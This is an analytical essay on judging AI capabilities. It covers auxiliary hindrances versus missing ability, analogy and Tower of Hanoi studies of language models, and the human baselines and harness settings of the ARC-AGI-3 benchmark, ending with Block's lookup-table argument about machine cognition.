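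The evidence also depends on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first, then look for traces of it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. Someone testing the network halfway through would not have known what to look for. The same review says that researchers have demonstrated this technique most completely in the controlled setting of grokking, and that grokking also occurs outside such algorithmic tasks. But large language models learn many tasks at once, and few of their mechanisms are understood as well as the rotation circuit. Interference could explain a failure in these models, but researchers still have to demonstrate it case by case.

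## How to tell a mere hindrance from a missing ability

Anyone defending a machine can blame every failure on some hindrance. When a model fails without writing out its steps, the defender can say it needed more room to work, and if it still fails after writing them out, the defender can say the question confused it. No result could count against this way of arguing, so the claim that a hindrance caused a failure deserves attention only if some possible result would refute it.

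Millière and Rathkopf suggest three conditions that a genuine auxiliary factor should meet. It must lower performance. It must be conceptually independent of the construct, the general ability the test is meant to measure. And the cause of the failure must lie in parts of the system other than those that explain its successes.

Poor eyesight that makes a pupil misread the small print on an arithmetic test meets all three conditions for a mere hindrance. The pupil does better with glasses, seeing is not part of arithmetic, and the fault is in the eyes. Not knowing how to carry also lowers a pupil's score, but carrying is part of adding, so that pupil lacks some of the ability being tested.

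An experiment can settle whether the first condition holds. The second depends on how people define the construct, so they can disagree about it while accepting the same data. The third requires some knowledge of how the system works and a careful reading of "explaining a success." A calculator's battery contributes to every correct sum without being part of the ability to add. The condition therefore makes sense only if explaining a success means explaining why the calculator gives the right number rather than another, which the battery does not do.

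### One puzzle in two alphabets

Letter-string analogies are puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying analogy. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet.

The same puzzle works in a made-up alphabet. Suppose the order is xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse. If b f z t changes to b f z n, the last letter has again moved one place, because n follows t in this order. To change p d i c in the same way, the solver finds c, sees that s follows it, and answers p d i s. Someone who used the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d.

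In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most types of letter-string puzzle, and concluded that it could reason by analogy. Critics suspected that it was relying on similar puzzles in its training text. They tested this with familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, which *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls counterfactual tasks. A model with a general method should do about as well on these as on the originals. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) gave GPT-3 puzzles in a made-up alphabet, and it did much worse than people on nearly every type.

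Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic test. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, making seven alphabets for each number, and also made alphabets out of symbols. They gave 263 people 14 puzzles each, and tested three GPT models with the alphabet printed in the prompt. On the simplest puzzles, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did much worse on the altered ones. Most people also failed harder puzzles, such as those that carry a change over from letters to numbers. On puzzles with one such complication, people got 36% right and GPT-4 27%.

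Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models were hindered by not understanding the new alphabets. They asked the models for the letter after or before a given one. Even where letters had moved, GPT-4 always got the next letter right and got the previous one right 97% of the time.

### Whether counting is part of the analogy

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, blamed a different hindrance, language models' poor counting. They argued that a model has to work out the letters' positions to solve a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet, so they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

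Their 2024 preprint of the same paper includes an example in the alphabet above, where q a h v changes to q a h m. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters' positions, which are 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17, counting from 0. It concluded that the last letter moves two places, used code again to find the letter two places after the f in k w b f, and correctly answered k w b t. Nobody had told it to use code or to pay attention to positions.

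GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code, and got 21.7% right when it couldn't. Webb and colleagues also told the coding version not to run any code, and it got 22.5% right, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions. Written reasoning alone helped a little. To test the supposed weakness directly, they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the made-up alphabet, and it was right only 10.8% of the time.

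The remaining failures also fit the explanation. In one type of puzzle, the model had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It got nine out of ten wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to find the size of the gap. Webb and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a new shuffled alphabet, in case GPT-4 had seen the published puzzles in training, and got nearly the same result.

Lewis and Mitchell objected that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only what it means for one letter to follow another in the given order, which is what they had set out to test. They added that Hofstadter's puzzles were never supposed to involve arithmetic. The code also turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve problems by recasting them in more familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did the recasting itself. Millière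 and Rathkopf mostly side with Webb and colleagues. They think that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet, but find this easier because they can look back at the list.

Counting clearly meets the first condition, since GPT-4's score rose when code did the counting. Whether it meets the second depends on what the test is meant to measure. Looking up positions is a separate task if the test measures the ability to find a rule in one string and apply it to another, but if the test measures the ability to grasp an unfamiliar order, the code does part of the work being tested.

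The third condition is the hardest to check. GPT-4 must also get from one letter to the next in the ordinary alphabet, though it can recall that order from training. If it uses the same internal machinery for an order it has just read, the failure lies in a part that helps explain its successes, and counting is not auxiliary. Nobody in this dispute examined GPT-4's internal computations. Lewis and Mitchell's check makes the question harder, because a model that can name the next letter almost perfectly should not need to count when the last letter moves just one place. Recognizing that one letter follows another may be harder for GPT-4 than naming the next letter on request, but that would need a separate test.

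Counting also can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They gave GPT-4 grids of digits with one cell missing. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's scores did not fall. GPT-4 had located the blank correctly in all nine test grids. So even if Webb and colleagues' explanation is right about shuffled alphabets, GPT-4 might still be less flexible than people.

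### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models Webb and colleagues' puzzles, 600 at each of two gap sizes. They do not mention giving the models a code tool.

| Model | Gap of one letter | Gap of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
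| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People scored 51.5% with a gap of two. GPT-5.4 easily beats that, as do three of the other models. With a gap of one, GPT-5.4 scored ten points lower at the low-effort setting, so the amount of reasoning still matters. A shuffled alphabet is evidently no barrier to language models in general. These results don't show whether GPT-4 had the ability, because a later model may have gained it.

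The weaker models' failures also need careful interpretation. With a gap of two, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the puzzles that require correcting one out-of-sequence letter. GPT-4 with code had failed all 20 puzzles of this type, but Webb and colleagues found that 16 of its answers followed another rule that also fitted the example. Sorting puzzles can be ambiguous in the same way. If x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the rule could be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. About 39% of people's errors followed an alternative rule like this. Long and colleagues accepted only the exact intended answer, so some of the newer models' errors may be reasonable answers too.

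### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made a more sweeping claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one step at a time.

In the best known of these puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, discs of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the largest disc, the solver must first move all the smaller ones to the spare peg, then move them back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disc takes 1 move, so *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767.

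The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to list every move. They did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight discs for the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were far from their length limit. They did no better when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

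### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Anthropic's model Claude Opus mostly wrote. He argued that the models had run into limits on output length. At about 10 tokens a move, the solution for 12 discs takes some 41,000 tokens, but the solution for 13 takes 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that most of the models could output. One model had cut a list short, writing that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, instead of listing the moves themselves. Their accuracy was very high, though he ran only a few trials.

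He also found that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models as failing these versions.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. They pointed out that the models already mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models typically made their first wrong move long before they could have run out of room, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs. Stopping early to save space would leave a list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move. Lawsen acknowledges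 that accuracy collapsed at puzzle sizes well below the point where the answers no longer fit, and suggests that the models misjudged how much room they had.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the limit on answer length explained the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through the puzzle a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still failed consistently from about eight discs, so the limit does not explain the failures. On River Crossing, the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with boats for two, including the three-pair puzzle that had defeated the other models. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The impossible puzzles had therefore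 badly distorted the earlier results for River Crossing.

Accumulated small errors are a less obvious hindrance. One wrong move spoils the whole solution, so if errors are independent, a model that makes each move correctly with probability *p* completes *m* moves without error with probability *pᵐ*.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of success at 99% accuracy per move | Chance of success at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
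| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

A model with a constant error rate can thus seem to collapse at a particular puzzle size, even though it chooses each move as well as it did on smaller puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that a sudden collapse points to pattern-matching. But they also give the formula above for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so sharpness alone can't distinguish genuine reasoning from pattern-matching.

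A constant error rate does not fully explain the failures either. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. The larger puzzle seems to have made each move harder, even though the rule for choosing a move is the same.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini, a later model, solved 73% of a series of increasingly long Tower of Hanoi problems without help. This suggests that the collapse at eight discs was specific to particular models, though Utsho and colleagues' results suggest that newer models have their own thresholds.

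### When help does the work

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further by preventing errors from adding up. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake, using fairly small models with no special training in reasoning. Each call to a model produced one move, and ordinary software passed the new position to the next call. For every move, the software collected answers until one led by a set number of votes.

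If each answer is right with probability *p*, the wrong answers all agree, and voting continues until one move is *k* votes ahead, the right move wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). At 99% accuracy and a required lead of four votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in 100 million. The chance of getting through all the moves is then about 99%, compared with practically zero without voting.

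The models could nearly always make the next move when that was all they had to do, but this result doesn't show that any of them could have solved the puzzle alone. The researchers had divided the task into steps beforehand, and their software kept track of the position and corrected errors, so the ability to solve the 20-disc puzzle belongs to the whole system.

One way to judge an aid is to ask whether it would help someone who lacks the ability being tested. On an arithmetic test, glasses would not help someone who can't add, but a list of answers would. A program that looks up the positions of letters would not help someone who could not spot the rule in an analogy, so GPT-4 must have contributed that part. Lawsen's program for the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, would let anyone with a computer produce all 32,767 moves. The models wrote the procedure, and the computer carried it out.

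Lawsen's result is therefore good evidence that a model understands the procedure, but no evidence that it can carry out a long series of logical steps. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test the second ability, so the steps are not an auxiliary demand in their study. They compare a model that answers with a program to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. They add that the solution to this puzzle is so well known that the models probably saw programs for it in training. A fairer test of whether a model understands the procedure would be to change the rules so that the standard program fails, and see whether the model can write a new one.

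But failures at execution are not enough to establish Shojaee and colleagues' broader conclusion that the models lack general reasoning abilities. A person who understands a procedure perfectly can still slip somewhere in a thousand moves, and the study gives no human scores to show how often people do. *LEAD* (2026) describes a more informative test. The prompt includes the best strategy, and the model must write down each move and the resulting position, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the discs.

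### What a model would do if it tried

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have proposed a different definition of these abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. This conditional account resembles what philosophers have long said about human abilities. For example, a sleeping pianist still has the ability to play, because she would succeed if she tried.

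Like Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence, the conditional account allows a capable model to fail, but the two call for different evidence. Millière and Rathkopf ask which parts of the system caused the failure, so they ultimately want to look inside it. Under the conditional account, an evaluator asks whether the model was trying and how reliably it succeeds when it tries, which can be investigated partly from behaviour. This account also makes reliability part of the capability. A model that makes the right move 99% of the time can reliably make a single move, but it can't reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, however well it can explain the method.

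The weak point is the word "tried". A language model may have no intentions in the ordinary sense, so someone has to specify what counts as trying. If the only sign of trying is success, every failure counts as not trying, and no result can refute the claim that a model has a capability. In Shojaee and colleagues' experiment, for example, the amount of reasoning shrank on the larger puzzles, so a defender could say that the models gave up and that the results are not evidence about their abilities. That might be true when an answer breaks off with a remark about length, but it is much less plausible when a model writes out dozens of moves and then puts a large disc on a small one.

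Claims about hidden competence can be tested if the person making them names the hindrance in advance and says what should happen without it. Webb and colleagues did this when they predicted that code would raise GPT-4's score; no improvement would have counted against their explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the claim that long answers caused the failures on the Tower of Hanoi by keeping each answer short, and the claim largely failed. A defender can always suggest another hindrance, but if evaluators remove one after another and the model still fails, it most likely lacks the ability.

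## Human baselines and test conditions in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games for testing AI models. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released it in March 2026. The foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games, while the best models scored below 1%. By September, a new model had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games. The apparent gap between models and people depends on which people the models are compared with and on what the test software lets a model remember.

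### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal and has to discover both by experimenting.

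Each game has several levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and assumed only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide. They want to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

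A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human took 10 actions and the model took 100, the ratio of human to model actions is 0.1 and the model scores 0.1², or 1%. If the model took 20 actions, it would score 25%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalize systems that get through a level by trying everything. Only moves in the game count as actions, however long the model thinks between them. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that clears only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67%.

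At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The highest AI score was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Decoder warned that this score and the 100% given for humans were on different scales. The human figure was the share of games that people had solved, while the AI figure measured efficiency.

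### What "100% solvable" meant

A game qualified if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it cleared every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games.

| Game | Attempts | Attempts that cleared every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
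| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 |

Participants solved the game in about 42% of attempts, or 45% excluding lp85, which far more people tried than any other game. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants got through about nine games on average, so the 100% human baseline is not any one person's score.

The foundation calls its requirement an "easy for humans" threshold, but two successes in ten is weak evidence that a game is easy. If only one person in ten can beat a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers beat it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. The foundation tested 414 candidate games, so some hard ones may have qualified by luck.

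On the other hand, the 42% probably understates what people can do. In bp35, only two of 14 testers cleared all nine levels, but four more cleared eight. The testers also had a reason to give up early, because they received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved. They had about 20 minutes for each game, yet half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes. Some of these testers might have succeeded if they had kept going, so lack of motivation may be an auxiliary factor for them, as it is for an animal that ignores the mark in a mirror test.

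These figures may not apply to the semi-private games, which ARC Prize reserves for official AI scores. It has published human results only for the public games. Its technical paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder.

### From the second-best player to the median

In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player, and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. It gave two reasons. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the baseline impossible to match. And under the old maximum, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored less than 100% overall, because extra efficiency on the other levels earned nothing.

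The two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so the strict baseline did not explain why the models had done so badly. This is unsurprising given the scoring formula, because a model that never finishes a level gets zero whichever human sets the baseline. If a model finishes a level in 100 actions, where the second-best person took 10 and the median person 15, switching the baseline from the second-best person to the median raises its score from 1% to 2.25%. In the April version of the technical paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

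The new baseline is the median among only the people who finished the level, though ARC Prize wrote that it reflects "more typical human play". According to *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, ARC Prize ranks these people by number of actions and takes the middle one, or, of the middle two, the one who took more actions. If two or three people finish, the baseline is the second-best player, as before. By the published figures, this happens on the last level, which counts most, in five of the 25 public games. Calling such a player typical when most people never finished the level is a mild case of anthropofabulation.

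An ordinary person would score well below 100% by the foundation's formula. Someone who clears four levels out of five, taking 20% more actions than the baseline on each, gets (1/1.2)² × 10/15, or 46%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published human games that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the forum critic momom2 estimated 40–80% from the graphs in the technical paper (*momom2's Shortform*). The announcement therefore exaggerated the gap between humans and models, but the gap was still very large, since even 40% is far above what any model scored at launch.

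### A player who forgets its own thoughts

OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. Its researchers looked at the recorded games and found two causes in the foundation's harness, the software that passes grids and actions between the game and the model.

After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies, but without that reasoning it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

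OpenAI then ran the model with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called "compaction", summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. A reader of the official results would have compared the model's 13% with a human baseline of 100%. With these settings and the estimate for the average tester, the model's 38% compares with a human score of 48%.

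The foundation accepted part of this criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but considers general settings "available to all API users" fair. He admits that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

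### GPT-6 Astra under two conditions

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it under two conditions, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first, the Standard harness, is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort.

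| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The foundation runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. Surprisingly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately reasons more in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. That would also fit Astra's high score with the Provider Adapter at the no-reasoning setting, where there should be little private reasoning to preserve, though compaction may have helped too. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing compaction and the preservation of reasoning separately.

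With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI to still need many more actions than people even after it could solve the games. The median includes only people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the typical tester's performance.

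The comparison favours Astra in other ways. The testers earned money for solving games, not for saving moves, and had limited time for each game. Astra could think at length before each move without losing points. The number of moves it made shows how much experience of a game it needed, which is what the foundation wanted to measure, but not how much computation it needed to use that experience.

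### Which condition is fair

The foundation defends the Standard harness as a way to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of engineers who build software around it. Chollet argues that ordinary people can play these games without special help, so an AGI should be able to as well. A common interface also allows direct comparisons between different companies' models.

The technical paper supports this position with an experiment. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three public games, and the foundation then tried it on the others. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The paper concludes that engineered harnesses do not carry over from familiar games to unfamiliar ones, but the example supports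 only the weaker conclusion that they do so unreliably.

The paper also argues that difficulty reading the grids cannot have held the models back, since Opus 4.6 read them well enough with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model run code on its record of the game, so the model's success does not show that it could read 64-by-64 grids equally well without code. The human testers, by contrast, saw the grids as pictures.

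The argument for the Provider Adapter starts from the foundation's policy of giving people and machines the same testing procedure. Human testers remember what they were thinking a move ago. A model in the Standard harness gets the same information about the game but loses most of its own thoughts, so the conditions differ even though the interface is the same. Models also have an advantage, because they can write notes and read them back word for word, while the human testers had no scratch pad.

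Lost reasoning lowers scores, so it meets Millière and Rathkopf's first condition for an auxiliary factor. Whether it is independent of the ability being tested depends on how that ability is defined. The foundation lists four parts: exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a solution. The list does not include deciding what to write down before one's reasoning is lost, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer test of those four abilities. The foundation could use the Standard harness to test whether a model can keep good notes, but it should count that as a separate ability.

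*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same table. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter certainly made a large difference, but it does not contain the rules of the games or a strategy for learning them. It only returns what the model has seen and worked out. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help in OpenAI's experiment and reached 38.3%, although on the public games, so most of the gap between that score and 99.9% probably comes from the model.

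Constantin is right about another comparison that spread widely after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement in one generation of models.

Neither score shows how general Astra's ability is. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside them. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, calls the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but thinks the key question is how robust the ability is. These are reasons to want more evidence after a success under either condition.

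### The human score on ARC-AGI-2

The foundation's previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, has a similar problem with its human score. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The leaderboard listed a human panel at 100% because at least two people had solved at least part of each puzzle within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and on the semi-private puzzles an average of roughly five succeeded, so the average tester solved only about half.

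On the first version of the benchmark, the leaderboard's human score of 98% came from one person, who tried all 100 private puzzles and solved 98. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people longer, about 300 seconds on average compared with 30 for the older ones. Its human score of 100% was measured differently, so comparing it with the earlier 98% would wrongly suggest that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people.

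Whether a model outperforms humans can depend on which of these baselines is used. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, far above the average tester but below the panel. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a separate reason for caution about this model: while solving a puzzle, the model referred to colours by the benchmark's number code, although nobody had told it the code or named the benchmark. It had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training, and a lower human baseline would not correct for that.

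### How to collect and report human results

Some benchmarks have no human results, only answers that their makers consider correct. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, compared such answers with people's responses. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people's responses agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was only 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. One official answer classed "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, so a model that answered as most people do would be marked wrong.

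Ying and colleagues recommend that evaluators

- collect answers from real people, in samples large enough for others to replicate the results;
- report the whole distribution of answers instead of only the most common one;
- record how strongly each person leans towards an answer and how sure they are;
- define the ability and its parts before choosing tasks to test it;
- use richer tasks that resemble situations outside the laboratory.

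They are mainly concerned with whether AI is *human-like*, meaning that it gives answers and makes mistakes similar to people's. A *human-level* system only has to do as well as people, by any method. They therefore say that their advice may not apply in the same way to ARC-AGI, which they describe as testing reasoning at the level of the best human experts. That description does not fit ARC-AGI-3, whose human testers were members of the public without special training.

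The first two recommendations suit ARC-AGI-3 well, since a claim of human-level ability also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Alongside the 100%, the foundation could report how many people tried each game, how many finished, and the average and spread of their scores under the formula it uses for AI. It could also test people outside San Francisco, where it held all its sessions. It has already released step-by-step records of the 342 attempts on the public games, which let OpenAI estimate the average tester's score. Nobody outside the foundation can make the same estimate for the semi-private games, which the foundation uses for the official AI scores.

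## Whether a non-human strategy can be real cognition

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and that it could fail the test just by not sounding like a person. He considered this a strong objection, but thought it would not matter if a machine managed to pass anyway.

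The problem returns when a machine does well but researchers find that it works in an unfamiliar way. According to Ned Block, Turing wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, machines and anything else intelligent. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes two ways a theory of mind can get this scope wrong. A theory is liberal if it ascribes mental states to things that lack them. Identifying pain with a tendency to groan and flinch is liberal, because an actor can have the tendency without the pain. A theory is chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them. Identifying pain with a brain state is chauvinist if creatures without brains can feel pain. Mechanistic chauvinism wrongly denies that a machine has cognition because of the method it uses.

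### A machine that stores every reply

Some facts about how a machine works do count against it. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives the best-known example. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and keeps those in which one party's replies all make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on.

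This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence of his own intelligence.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. His argument rules out only one kind of process, and it does not require the process to be human. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work by very different mechanisms from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent for that reason.

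In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro objects that nobody could build a machine that looks up its replies in a table covering every possible conversation. Even if the judge makes only ten remarks and chooses each from 1,000 possibilities, the programmers need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, replies for the last turn alone. Language models are not tables of this kind. Gilestro estimates that Llama 3.1 70B is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text it learned from, so it cannot have stored all of that text, though it may have memorized particular passages.

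This is a good reply to anyone who says language models are lookup tables, but it does not weaken Block's argument. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and an imaginary case is enough to refute a definition.

When a language model repeats a passage from its training text, it echoes the person who wrote the passage, as the stored pun echoes its author. When it writes something nobody wrote before, there is no earlier author to credit, so a critic who says the model only echoes people needs a different argument. Block himself allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people built it.

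### Generality and flexibility

Block admits that he cannot say much about what his machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing and suggests that it may involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving. Millière and Rathkopf are more definite. They think a system's competence depends on how general and flexible its computations are, not on whether they resemble ours. They sum up the opposing view in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

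A giant table of memorized sums fails this standard because it has no general rule. A method can still meet the standard if it uses a table, as the one children learn at school does. That table holds only the 100 sums of two single digits, but with a rule for carrying, it is enough to add numbers of any length. A table of every sum of two numbers of up to twenty digits would need 10⁴⁰ entries. The small networks that add by rotating angles also have a general rule, although it is not the one taught in schools.

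Test scores alone cannot always reveal the difference. The list in Block's machine covers every remark it could receive within its hour, so the machine would pass any test of that length. An evaluator could expose it only by looking inside or by continuing the conversation past the hour. Generality in Millière and Rathkopf's sense is therefore a property of the computation, and a high score is only evidence of it.

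In 2025 Edoardo Loru and colleagues compared six language models with ordinary people at judging the credibility of news outlets. Gilestro reports that the models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nonetheless described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge because it relied on associations between words, a judgment Gilestro calls a double standard.

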